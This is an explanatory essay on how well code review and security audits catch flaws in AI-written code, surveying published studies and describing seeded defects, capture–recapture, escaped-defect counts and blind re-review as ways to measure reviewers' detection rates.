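Some defects get past the author, the tests, the AI reviewer and the person who approves the change. A security audit may catch them later, because an auditor searches the finished code for ways to attack it. For example, if the shop's refund page reads the customer's account number from the browser's request, anyone who edits the request can claim a refund on someone else's order. The tests pass because honest customers get the right amount, and a busy reviewer may never ask where the account number comes from.

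If an auditor finds a security flaw in code that a reviewer approved, review missed it, but if the code came straight from a model, the audit shows only that a reviewer would have had something to catch. Most published vulnerability rates for AI-written code come from code that nobody had reviewed or whose review history is unknown.

| Audit design | Evidence of a flaw | Had the code passed review? | Main weakness |
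|---|---|---|---|
| Scan code generated for a test | A scanner alert | No | Alerts can be false, and the tasks may be unusual |
| Scan public repositories | A scanner alert | Usually unknown | It is often unclear which lines an AI wrote |
| Attack a working application | A successful attack | No | It covers only the attacks that someone wrote |
| Trace a known flaw to the change that added it | A flaw that someone reported | Often yes, and the log may show it | It leaves out flaws that nobody has found |

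### Scans of generated code

A security scanner usually reads code without running it and raises an alert when it finds a risky pattern, such as a database command assembled from text that a customer typed. The alert is false if the program has already made the text safe somewhere else. The refund page is missing a check, but a scanner would probably raise no alert on it, because programs read account numbers from requests all the time.

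Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, recounts the best-known early result, from 2021. Researchers gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios built around well-known weaknesses and judged about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool, so this figure is now out of date.

In 2025 Veracode, a security company that sells code scanning, had more than 100 models complete 80 coding tasks and reported that 45% of the results failed its security tests. Newer and larger models did no better, according to the summary in Surikov (2026), *Securing AI-Generated Code*.

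Surikov's own scans cover more recent models. He gave four Claude models 26 requests for Python code, 20 times each, and ran two scanners on the results. The share of programs with at least one alert ranged from 46% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which looks no better than Copilot in 2021.

These percentages can't be compared across studies, because the studies used different tasks and different ways of finding flaws. They are also a poor guide to everyday code. Surikov chose requests that each give the model a chance to make a particular mistake, such as storing a password badly. If only one everyday task in ten offers such a chance, a 45% failure rate on those tasks means 4.5% of all tasks go wrong in this way.

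The largest comparison with human-written code is Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*. They took 507,044 functions from public projects and had three models write each function again from its description and first line. Then they ran the scanner Semgrep on all versions.

| Language | Functions | Human versions with an alert | AI versions with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
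| Python | 285,249 | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 221,795 | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |

The models' functions were also much shorter. In Python, ChatGPT's averaged 6.9 lines and people's 12.7, so ChatGPT had nearly three times as many alerts per line. But a simple total doesn't show which weaknesses the alerts were for. More than half of the alerts on human Python code were for poor handling of unusual conditions, while ChatGPT's code had six times as many alerts as human code for letting an outsider run commands on the computer.

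The study tested models that were already old when it appeared, including a ChatGPT version from April 2023. A more lasting problem is that the human functions came from popular projects, where colleagues may have reviewed and repaired them, while the AI versions were raw output. Review could therefore explain some of the gap. To separate the effect of review from the effect of who wrote the code, the researchers would have needed AI-written functions that a project had accepted.

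### Attacks on working applications

A successful attack is much better evidence of a vulnerability than an alert. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks built from 28 scenarios. It first tests whether each application works, then attacks it. In the original results, the attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working applications.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a more recent run. When the request didn't mention security, a model produced 26 working applications from the 28 scenarios, and 17 of them (65%) withstood every attack. When the model also received security requirements, 18 of 21 working applications (86%) withstood every attack.

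The share of working applications that were secure rose by 21 percentage points, but the number that were both working and secure rose by only one, because five fewer applications worked. In two similar runs with an agent, the share rose from 16 of 23 to 15 of 18 and from 18 of 24 to 16 of 19, but the number of secure, working applications fell. A manager who saw only the percentages would call all three runs a success.

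An application that survives the attacks may still be insecure, because the researchers try only the attacks they have prepared. These studies also leave out review, and in most of them the model starts from an empty folder. In workplaces, agents usually add to existing code, which can have its own flaws.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether agents copy those flaws (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026). They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a dangerous memory error, removed the code there, and asked agents to write it again. They used two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't. They then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the original error.

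GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the error in 91 of 100 attempts when the similar code was safe, but in only 42 of 100 when it was unsafe. The average drop across five models was 35 percentage points. A general reminder about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's figures to 100 and 68, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. An instruction to follow the project's style widened the gap for every model. The effect was much smaller, averaging 3.4 points, for new web applications that were only placed beside insecure ones.

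Reviewers often judge new code by whether it fits the code around it, and these flaws do fit. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to explain their unsafe code, about three-quarters of the answers cited similar unsafe code elsewhere in the project.

When asked whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the memory error about 70% of the time. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 12% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 6%, while the other three models never did. All the code was faulty, as in *Broken by Default*, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Still, a reviewer can ask the question with almost no effort.

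If agents copy what they find, a flaw that gets through review also creates work beyond its own repair. The earlier example of the reviewer's choice counted 1,200 minutes for a missed flaw. The true figure is higher if three later changes repeat the mistake before anyone notices, and careful reading then saves more time.

### Files that credit an AI

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. Of the 7,117 they could use, 861 (12.1%) had at least one weakness that the scanner CodeQL recognized. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python files by the two main tools, ChatGPT and Copilot, and lower for JavaScript and TypeScript.

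The 12.1% is lower than the laboratory figures partly because these were ordinary files rather than tests of known weak points. But there is no human baseline, and about 91% of the files credited ChatGPT versions from early 2024 or earlier. People who credit a chatbot in a comment may also be students or beginners more often than professionals.

The AI may not have written the flawed lines. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything after the comment as AI-written, but the first weakness typically appeared 43 lines further down, in code a person could have written. The study also doesn't record whether anyone reviewed the files, so the 861 flawed ones can't be counted as failures of review.

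### Merged and rejected changes

To learn what reviewers miss, researchers need changes that someone has accepted or rejected. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used keywords and a language model to select 675 security-related changes from 33,596 agent-written changes on GitHub. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change and kept only the new alerts. They found at least one new alert in 104 of the 675 changes (15.4%).

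Maintainers had merged 354 of the changes and rejected 219, and the rest were still open. The percentages that Rabbi and colleagues give for each agent imply these totals:

| Change | Merged | Rejected | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an alert | 51 | 29 | 64% |
| Added no alert | 303 | 190 | 61% |

Maintainers approved changes with a new alert about as often as changes without one (the ratio of the approval rates is 1.04). This is close to the comparison that defines review theater. If every alert were a real vulnerability, approval would have been no evidence that a change was free of vulnerabilities. These changes were about security, so the maintainers should already have had it in mind.

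Nobody confirmed the alerts, however. Over a third of the individual alerts concerned text-matching patterns that run very slowly on certain inputs, which matters only if an attacker can supply the input. A maintainer who merged such a change may have understood this. Peralta and colleagues found that many rejections have nothing to do with the code, which makes any effect of careful review harder to detect. With only 80 flagged changes, the data are consistent with maintainers being anywhere from 9 percentage points less likely to 14 points more likely to merge a flagged change.

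*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) similarly found that the effect of a "silent" agent-written change on the number of vulnerabilities had no influence on whether maintainers accepted it. But 98.5% of the changes left that number unchanged, so maintainers had few chances to show any judgment. The net count also misses some new vulnerabilities, because a change that fixes one and adds another is counted as having no effect.

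Together these studies suggest that reviewers don't screen out what a free scanner flags. A company could fix that without better reviewers by running the scanner automatically before each merge. The studies don't show how many exploitable flaws reviewers let through.

### From a known flaw back to its approval

The most direct method starts from a confirmed vulnerability. An investigator traces the fix back to the change that caused the flaw, as Yang and colleagues did for ordinary bugs, and checks who wrote and approved that change. Doing this for agents' code would produce a list of real flaws that particular reviews had missed.

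The hard step in these audits is establishing that an agent wrote the code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for signs of agents in fixes linked to published security advisories, warns that an instruction file for agents shows only that a project uses them or is ready to, not that an agent wrote the lines in question. Developers can also paste in an agent's code under their own names, and any flaw in it is then attributed to them.

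*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) applies a rough version of the method to all kinds of bugs, using over 60 million bug fixes. Whenever a person fixed a bug, the researchers checked whether an agent had made the previous edit to the same file. If agents make 10% of a project's edits and cause a proportional share of its bugs, about 10% of the fixes should follow an agent's edit. For Claude Code, the actual rate was a third of what its share of edits predicted. For two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, it was 38% and 56% of the predicted rate.

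That is evidence against the idea that agents fill projects with bugs, but the count includes only fixes by people, and developers who use an agent to write code probably use it to repair that code too. In the same data, 55% of Claude Code's edits contained words associated with bug fixes, a rate 1.32 times that of people in the same projects. If many of those edits repaired its own mistakes, the count excludes those mistakes. Also, the previous edit to a file often isn't the one that caused the bug.

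### Four hundred applications, two opposite trends

Andročec tested whether adding a paragraph of security requirements to the prompt makes an agent's code safer. He wrote specifications for 100 web applications. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with the paragraph added. The paragraph told the agent, for example, to store passwords safely and to let users act only on their own data. He then ran the same scanners on all 400 applications.

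| | Plain prompt | With security paragraph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 4,019 | 2,702 | −33% |
| High-severity findings | 301 | 398 | +32% |
| High-severity findings in the agents' own code | 103 | 54 | −48% |
| High-severity findings in outside packages | 198 | 344 | +74% |

A manager could conclude that the paragraph made the applications a third better or a third worse, depending on which row they read. To meet the requirements, the agents installed about twice as many *packages* (ready-made software written by other people), and many of these rely on other packages with published vulnerabilities. Some of the additions were pointless. Of 38 pairs of applications whose specifications had no user accounts, 36 included a package for logins or sessions in the version with the paragraph, compared with 17 in the plain version.

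Nobody knows how many of the findings were real, because Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them. The scanners reported 7,553 findings, and he set aside 832 as probably false. Of the 6,721 that remained, 961 were purely informational. Another 1,471 were about outdated or vulnerable packages, where the vulnerability may be real but the application may never use the affected part. Just over half of all the findings came from a scan that only examines the application's responses and mostly detects problems such as missing security settings in the pages sent to the browser.

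The comparison between the two prompts is still useful because the same scanners made the same sorts of mistakes on both sides. It supports the claim that adding a security paragraph to the prompt improves basic settings and probably the agents' own code, but not the claim that it reduces successful attacks by a third. The most practical result for a reviewer is that the agents' code may look cleaner while most of the serious alerts come from a few lines naming packages, which she is likely to skip.

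### What 14 engineers noticed

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and AI tools, then observed 14 of them doing a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task had room for a security problem.

Two of the 14 caught a problem that nobody had pointed out. One read the code for a page that updates user profiles and saw the same mistake as in the refund example: the code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone's profile. The other finished the task and asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack he hadn't considered. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had problems.

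With 14 participants, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. They also knew the code would never reach a customer, and one said he wouldn't have accepted the result in his real job. But the interview had just reminded them all of security, which should have made them more alert than usual. The paper is inconsistent about their first prompts, reporting in one place that none mentioned security and in another that 12 of the 14 didn't.

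The engineers' years of experience and familiarity with AI didn't predict who would notice, though a group this small could hardly have revealed such a pattern. Of the two who noticed, one read the code and the other asked the AI directly about security. The second approach is consistent with the checklist experiment by Braz and colleagues, where one sentence of instruction produced most of the effect.

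### How an audit becomes theater

Like a code review approval, a clean audit report is good evidence only if vulnerable software would have been less likely to receive one. Companies often buy audits because customers ask for them, and a customer who sees only the summary can't tell a thorough search from a superficial one.

The number of alerts is the easiest part of an audit to report and to manipulate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied security warning signs in changes on GitHub. One of its search patterns at first matched ordinary lines that load other files, which inflated the count for that class of weakness about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. A company that made the same correction between two audits could report that it had eliminated 99% of those weaknesses without changing its software. A single change can also distort the total, as when one rejected change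 accounted for 109 of the 853 alerts that Rabbi and colleagues counted.

The scope of an audit matters as much. Andročec's code scanners reported about 7 findings per application in Python and in JavaScript but only 0.6 in PHP, because his PHP scanner found almost nothing and he had no tool that checked PHP packages. PHP wasn't safer, since all three languages had about 11 findings each when he scanned the running applications. A firm that ordered only the code scan for a PHP product would have received a nearly spotless report. The same thing happens when a firm leaves its oldest system out of the audit, or excludes outside packages because its engineers didn't write them.

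Metrics can still become theater after the audit, when engineers close the findings. Tracking tools typically let them close a finding as repaired, as a false alarm, or as a risk the company accepts. All three can be legitimate. But suppose an audit produces 100 findings, of which 10 are serious and hard to repair, and a manager sets a target of closing 90% within a month. The quickest way to meet the target is to dismiss or patch the 90 minor findings. The dashboard then shows 90% progress, even though all 10 serious vulnerabilities remain.

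Even a genuine repair attempt needs checking. An engineer can make an attack fail by blocking the exact text the auditor typed, which leaves the hole open to slightly different text. Sun and colleagues inspected their own repairs by hand to rule this out. When Surikov had models repair their code automatically, total alerts fell, but 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a kind of alert that hadn't been there before. A company that retests only the original finding would record each of those repairs as a success.

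### Is human code any safer?

Reports about insecure AI code often leave out that people write insecure code too. That is a good objection, and recent data from real projects support it better than the laboratory comparison by Cotroneo and colleagues supports the opposite view.

Kraishan searched code changes made on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025 for patterns that suggest eight kinds of security weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of 7,708 changes written by AI agents and 4.6% of 1,225 written by people. Agents were less likely to leave passwords in the code, for instance. Claude Code was the exception, with matches in 9.5% of its changes, but its typical change was nearly ten times as long as a person's, which leaves more room for a match. Per line of code, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

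Projects undid 6.1% of OpenAI Codex's merged changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent. These results don't prove that agents write safer code, because people may have given them easier work, and code that matches a vulnerability pattern isn't always vulnerable. But the results make it hard to argue that agents' code in these projects was generally much worse than people's.

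For review, though, the number of flaws matters as well as the rate, and at Meta the amount of code each developer sends to review may have tripled in a year. Suppose a team used to write 100 flaws a year and its reviewers caught 60, so that 40 reached customers. If agents introduce flaws at the same rate as people but the team produces three times as much code, there will be 300 flaws. Reviewers who still catch 60% will miss 120. To keep the number reaching customers at 40, they would have to catch 87% while reading three times as much code.

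## How to measure the share of defects that review finds

To know whether reviewers are keeping up as the volume of code grows, a manager needs this figure:

detection rate = defects found in review / (defects found in review + defects missed)

Long before today's review tools, early studies of Fagan's inspections reported the percentage of all defects that inspection found, as Krutauz and colleagues recount. A company can count the defects that review found by reading the review comments, but missed defects are harder to count because nobody has seen them yet. The company can estimate their number by planting defects, comparing two reviews of the same code, waiting for failures, or reviewing approved changes again.

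### Planting known defects

Seeded defects avoid the problem of the unknown total, because the company decides how many there are. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose faults like those that have escaped before, such as a refund rule that is wrong by one day.
2. Put each fault in an otherwise ordinary change, along with a private record of where it is.
3. Send the change to review in the usual way, and note whether the reviewer identifies that fault.
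4. Tell the reviewer, remove the fault, and have her review the clean version.

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 40 planted defects. The detection rate is 14/40, or 35%. With so few defects, luck matters a great deal, and the standard way to show this is a 95% interval. One good formula for a proportion p out of n trials, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 14 of 40 planted defects, the catch rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 50%. If they catch 20 of 40 the next quarter, the rate has risen by 15 percentage points, but a difference that large could easily be chance. Planting 160 defects would roughly halve the width of the interval but take four times the work.

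The rate also gives a rough count of the real defects. If the same reviewers found 21 real defects in the same period, and real defects are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 60 real defects (21/0.35), and the reviewers missed about 39 of them.

That assumption is weak because an engineer who has to invent 40 faults will tend to write obvious ones, like a deleted line or a reversed comparison, and reviewers will catch more of these than of the subtle faults that reach customers. Copying faults from past failures helps. A company should also vary where it puts the faults. *First Come First Served* (2022) planted two defects in one change and found that the chance of spotting one of them depended on where its file came in the list. More than 70% of participants thought the position had made no difference.

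The organization should also plan the scoring in advance. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can repair rule violations, used 30 small changes to copies of ten open-source projects, 25 with planted defects and 5 correct. Before submitting each defective change, the researchers wrote an automatic check for its defect and confirmed that the check found it in the new version but not in the original code. Correct changes are also worth including, because they reveal reviewers who catch every planted defect by objecting to everything.

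If the company relies on a reminder to remove planted defects, one could ship, so the merge tool should refuse any change that still contains one, even after an approval. Planted defects should also stay out of any code that agents read while they work, because Sun and colleagues found that agents copy unsafe code from the surrounding project.

### Rare targets and planted threats

Planting defects can also change how well people look for them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for tools such as hammers. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It also appeared in a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted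 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may be because some items have shapes that are harder to see.

None of these people were reading code. Finding a gun in an X-ray takes seconds and depends on recognizing a shape, while finding a wrong refund rule takes reasoning. The numbers therefore don't apply to code review, but the cause of the misses may. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and traced the misses mainly to drifting attention. Attention is just as likely to drift in someone reading her twentieth correct change of the day.

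The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes Wolfe's attempts, which included forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also caused more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets out instead. Participants looked for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a T. Another 50 displays, mixed in with these, always had a T and were followed by feedback. With the extra displays, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary ones, and false alarms didn't rise. In a later version that added O as a second target, participants whose extra displays had only Ts became no better at finding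 Os.

If planted defects make code reviewers more alert, a company that plants them will measure a higher detection rate than it had before. The company benefits for as long as it keeps planting defects, but it doesn't learn what the old rate was. If it plants only wrong conditions, reviewers may not get better at finding security holes, and the company won't learn how often they find them. Planting also isn't always better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

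For years, airport X-ray machines have added stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' real bags, a technique called *threat image projection*. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, the picture disappears and the screener has to inspect the bag again, because it might also contain a real weapon. Code reviewers also need to look again after finding a defect planted to test them, since a person who has found one defect may stop reading.

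In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores did better in the covert tests, so scores on planted threats do reflect skill at finding real ones. But the scores overstated how much screeners catch, since they caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones. An earlier study at another airport may explain the gap, because screeners there judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic.

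The airport's average score rose over the four years. As it approached 90%, the scores became less useful for telling screeners apart, a problem like the one with coverage near 100%. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the stored pictures. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures. A company that reuses its planted defects should expect the same problem.

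Judging one person takes many planted threats. About 100 per screener were enough for a first indication while the images were still challenging. Over the full four years, the average needed was 125, or 214 for the higher reliability that researchers recommend when a score affects someone's job. The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags. If a company planted defects in 2.9% of changes and a reviewer handled 40 changes a week, she would need about 86 weeks to see 100 of them. A company can therefore use planted defects to measure a department, but they are a poor way to rank its reviewers.

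### The Linux patches

Screeners know that the machines test them, but Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota didn't tell Linux developers about their test. In 2020, they sent the developers *patches* (code changes) from anonymous email accounts to show that an attacker could slip a vulnerability into the open-source operating system by hiding it in a small fix.

IEEE S&P accepted a paper about submitting buggy patches to Linux and later investigated it. According to the conference's program committee (2021), the researchers' accounts sent five patches. One was unrelated to the study. Another turned out to be correct, and Linux accepted it. The other three were buggy, and the maintainers accepted none of them.

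Rejecting all three invalid patches doesn't establish a detection rate of 100%, because maintainers can reject or ignore a patch without finding its bug. The Linux Foundation's advisory board concluded that review had worked as intended, but it said developers had "caught, or ignored" the patches, as quoted in TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* (2021). The program committee noted that the reasons for rejection weren't necessarily related to the bugs. Three patches are also far too few to measure a detection rate, since maintainers who let through 60% of such patches would still reject all three about 6% of the time. The committee found that the experiment didn't convincingly support the paper's main claims, so it is also weak evidence that Linux review fails.

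In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, the University of Minnesota researchers admitted that their experiment had wasted reviewers' time, though they had tried to limit the waste by keeping each buggy patch under five lines. In April 2021, more bad patches arrived from the same group. They came from a different project, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, assumed that the experiment had resumed. He called for a ban on the university and a new review of everything it had contributed. The review took more than 80 developers, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The researchers withdrew the paper, and the university apologized for what it called an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

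The program committee objected that the researchers had deceived people without their consent, hadn't debriefed them, and had risked putting bugs into critical software. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have taught the researchers at least as much. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) proposes a similar standard for security research, allowing deception only if less deceptive methods won't work and it wouldn't significantly harm bystanders.

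Some people thought the outrage was excessive. One commenter on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the news site LWN, pointed out that his employer sends staff fake phishing emails without asking each of them first. Another replied that someone senior authorizes those tests and that employees have usually agreed to terms that allow monitoring. I think the reply is right. By that standard, a company can plant defects fairly if it tells reviewers that it does so and how it will use the results, without saying which changes are affected. It shouldn't send planted defects to outside projects whose maintainers haven't agreed to the test. Reviewers who know about the test will probably be somewhat more careful, so it will slightly overstate the share of defects that review finds, but losing their trust would be a much bigger problem.

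### Comparing two reviews of the same code

The second method, *capture–recapture*, needs no planted defects. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many of a later catch have marks. Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories applied it to software reviews in 1992.

Two people review the same code without seeing each other's comments. Someone then confirms which reported problems are real defects and which ones both reviewers found. Suppose the first finds 12 defects, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If she is equally good at finding all the other defects, her 10 are half of the total, so there are 20:

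N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, which leaves 4 of the estimated 20. The detection rate is 60% for the first reviewer, 50% for the second and 80% for the pair.

The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. If the reviewers had shared 5 defects instead of 6, it would be 24, and if they had shared 7, it would be about 17. It therefore matters whether two vaguely worded comments describe the same bug. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because a mistaken report usually comes from only one reviewer.

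The most serious weakness is shared blind spots. Suppose the code has 30 defects, and 10 of them are security holes that neither reviewer knows how to recognize. The reviewers find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common, as before. The formula again gives 20, because the security holes don't affect the calculation. The pair appear to have found 80% of the defects when they have found only 16 of 30, or 53%. In milder cases, some defects are harder for everyone to find, so both reviewers find mostly the easy ones. This increases the overlap and again makes the estimated total too low. If the reviewers instead divide the work, with one checking security and the other checking calculations, they will find few of the same defects, and the formula will greatly overestimate how many remain.

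There are more elaborate formulas for these situations. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by two assumptions.

| | All reviewers equally skilled | Reviewers differ in skill |
|---|---|---|
| All defects equally easy to find | M0 | Mt |
| Some defects easier than others | Mh | Mth |

The simple formula above is an Mt model, because it lets one reviewer be better than the other but treats all defects as equally easy. Lionel Briand and colleagues compared such models in 2000 using data from actual inspections. They found that with too few inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates could be much too low. They recommended an Mh model with a formula known as the jackknife. In its simplest form, with k reviewers who find D different defects, of which f₁ were found by just one person, it is

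N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

If four reviewers find 16 defects, and 8 of those were each found by only one reviewer, the estimated total is 16 + 8 × 3/4 = 22. A large number of defects found by only one reviewer suggests that there are others nobody found. The estimate still leaves out defects that none of the reviewers are able to recognize.

*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for capture–recapture at four inspectors and calls this the method's main problem. Few companies will pay four people to read one change. Some firms may record how many defects each inspector found but not which ones. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a way to use such counts, but it requires data from several inspected items, while capture–recapture can assess a single item.

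AI reviewers make it easy to get four reviews, but similar models tend to miss the same defects, so they are a bad substitute for four people. A company that used the overlap between their reviews to estimate how many defects remain would get a number that is too low. Pairing one AI review with one human review is better, though both will still miss some of the same defects, such as a failure to meet a requirement that appears nowhere in the project.

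### Waiting for failures

A company can also wait for missed defects to turn up. If review found 30 defects in a set of changes and users or engineers later found 20 more, the detection rate is 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%. Engineers have long used this ratio under names such as *defect removal efficiency* and *inspection yield*, and *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) includes both terms. This method needs no extra reviews and uses real defects in real code.

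But early estimates of this rate are too high, because some escaped defects haven't surfaced yet. Suppose that of the 20 escaped defects, 5 surface in the first month, 10 within three months and all 20 within a year. The measured rate is 30/35, or 86%, after one month and 75% after three months, and it reaches 60% only after a year. A manager who compared this month's changes with last year's would wrongly conclude that review had improved a lot. She should compare changes of the same age instead, for example by counting only the defects that surfaced within 90 days of each merge.

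A team that starts using coding agents is especially likely to make this mistake. Suppose its reviewers have always found 30 defects a quarter while customers reported 20. The team's output triples and reviewers keep catching the same share of defects, so they now find 90 a quarter. For a while, customers still report about 20, because they are mostly running into defects in last year's code. A dashboard that divides the defects found in review by all the defects found that quarter will show a rise from 60% (30/50) to 82% (90/110). The rise comes entirely from the delay in customer reports, and it will disappear when defects in the new code begin to surface.

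The company also has to trace each failure to the change that caused it, and whoever last edited the faulty lines may only have reformatted them. Missing code is even harder to trace. If the shop forgot to exclude gift cards from refunds, the fix adds new lines, so there are no faulty lines to trace back. The defect then isn't counted as one that the review of the original change missed.

Every failure that nobody reports or traces makes review look better. If support staff close 10 of the 20 reports as customer mistakes, the detection rate rises from 60% to 75% with no change in the code. An engineer can also raise the rate by quietly fixing a bug as part of another change, and reviewers can raise it by recording style remarks as defects. Even with honest reporting, some defects are never discovered, so the measured rate is best read as an upper limit.

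Escaped defects can show where review fails even when they can't give a reliable rate. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared security defects that reviewers caught in Google's Chromium OS with ones they missed. Defects were more likely to escape when the change touched several directories or the review was shorter. Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to notice a security defect. The paper's suggested explanations are fatigue and less time per review, though busy reviewers may have been given harder changes. The researchers chose cases by whether the defect had escaped, so their data can't show what share escaped overall. But a company could use the same comparison to decide which changes need a second reviewer.

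### Reviewing approved changes again

The last method is to search for missed defects without waiting for them to surface. Someone picks approved changes at random and gives them to a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first reviewer's comments. Ideally she also doesn't know the changes were approved, since that would suggest there is nothing to find. She gets enough time to read carefully, and another person checks the defects she reports. She should know the code well, because research on formal inspections concluded that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found.

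Suppose a team approves 1,000 changes in a quarter after catching 30 defects in review. A second reviewer reads 250 of the approved changes and finds 3 defects. If she catches 60% of the defects in front of her, the estimate goes like this:

missed defects = 3 × (1,000 / 250) / 0.6 = 20

The team's detection rate is then 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%. If the company assumed the second reviewer was perfect, it would estimate only 12 missed defects and a rate of 71%. The company can check her detection rate by planting a few defects in the changes she receives, and she would then also see defects more often.

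The company can learn very little from a sample with only 3 defects. Because counts vary by chance, the true average could reasonably be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The team may therefore have missed between 4 and 58 defects, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 34% to 88%.

In general, if a share d of approved changes have a defect and the second reviewer catches a share s of them, the number of changes she must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

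n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d × s)

With d = 2% and s = 60%, n is about 249. To find 20 defects, she would need to read around 1,670 changes, which at 50 minutes each would take about 1,390 hours, or 35 working weeks. Even then, the interval would run from about 12 to 31 defects.

Finding nothing is also weak evidence. If she finds no defects in 100 approved changes, reading every approved change could still turn up defects in as many as 3% of them. Since she catches only 60% of defects, up to 5% of approved changes could be defective.

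Sampling by risk finds more defects for the same effort. Suppose 100 of the team's 1,000 approved changes involve payments or logins, and those contain 10 of the 20 missed defects. If she reads all 100 and only 150 of the rest, she should find about 7 defects, instead of the 3 she would find by reading 250 changes at random. The company has to scale up each group's count separately, or its estimate of total missed defects will be far too high.

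An AI reviewer could do much of this reading. Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 per review in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, so it could read 1,670 changes for around $5,000. But it also reported about six findings per change. Checking more than 10,000 findings at 5 minutes each would take someone about 875 hours. That is less than 1,390 hours, but the saving is much smaller than the price suggests. The AI reviewer also shouldn't be the one that originally reviewed the changes, or be closely related to the agent that wrote them.

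### Choosing a method

| Method | Main cost | Delay | Why the detection rate may be wrong | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects | Writing realistic faults and removing them | Days | Too high if the faults are easy or reviewers expect them | Plant obvious faults |
| Capture–recapture | Two to four full reviews of the same code | Days | Too high if reviewers share blind spots | Let reviewers compare notes |
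| Escaped defects | Tracing each failure to its change | Months | Too high if failures are late, unreported or untraced | Don't record failures |
| Blind second review | Hundreds of careful readings | Weeks | Too high if the second reviewer misses defects too | Pick a hurried second reviewer |

All four methods usually overstate the share of defects that review finds, so a low result is more believable than a high one. If reviewers catch 35% of planted defects, they probably catch no more than 35% of comparable real ones, but a rate of 90% may only mean that the planted defects were too easy to find.

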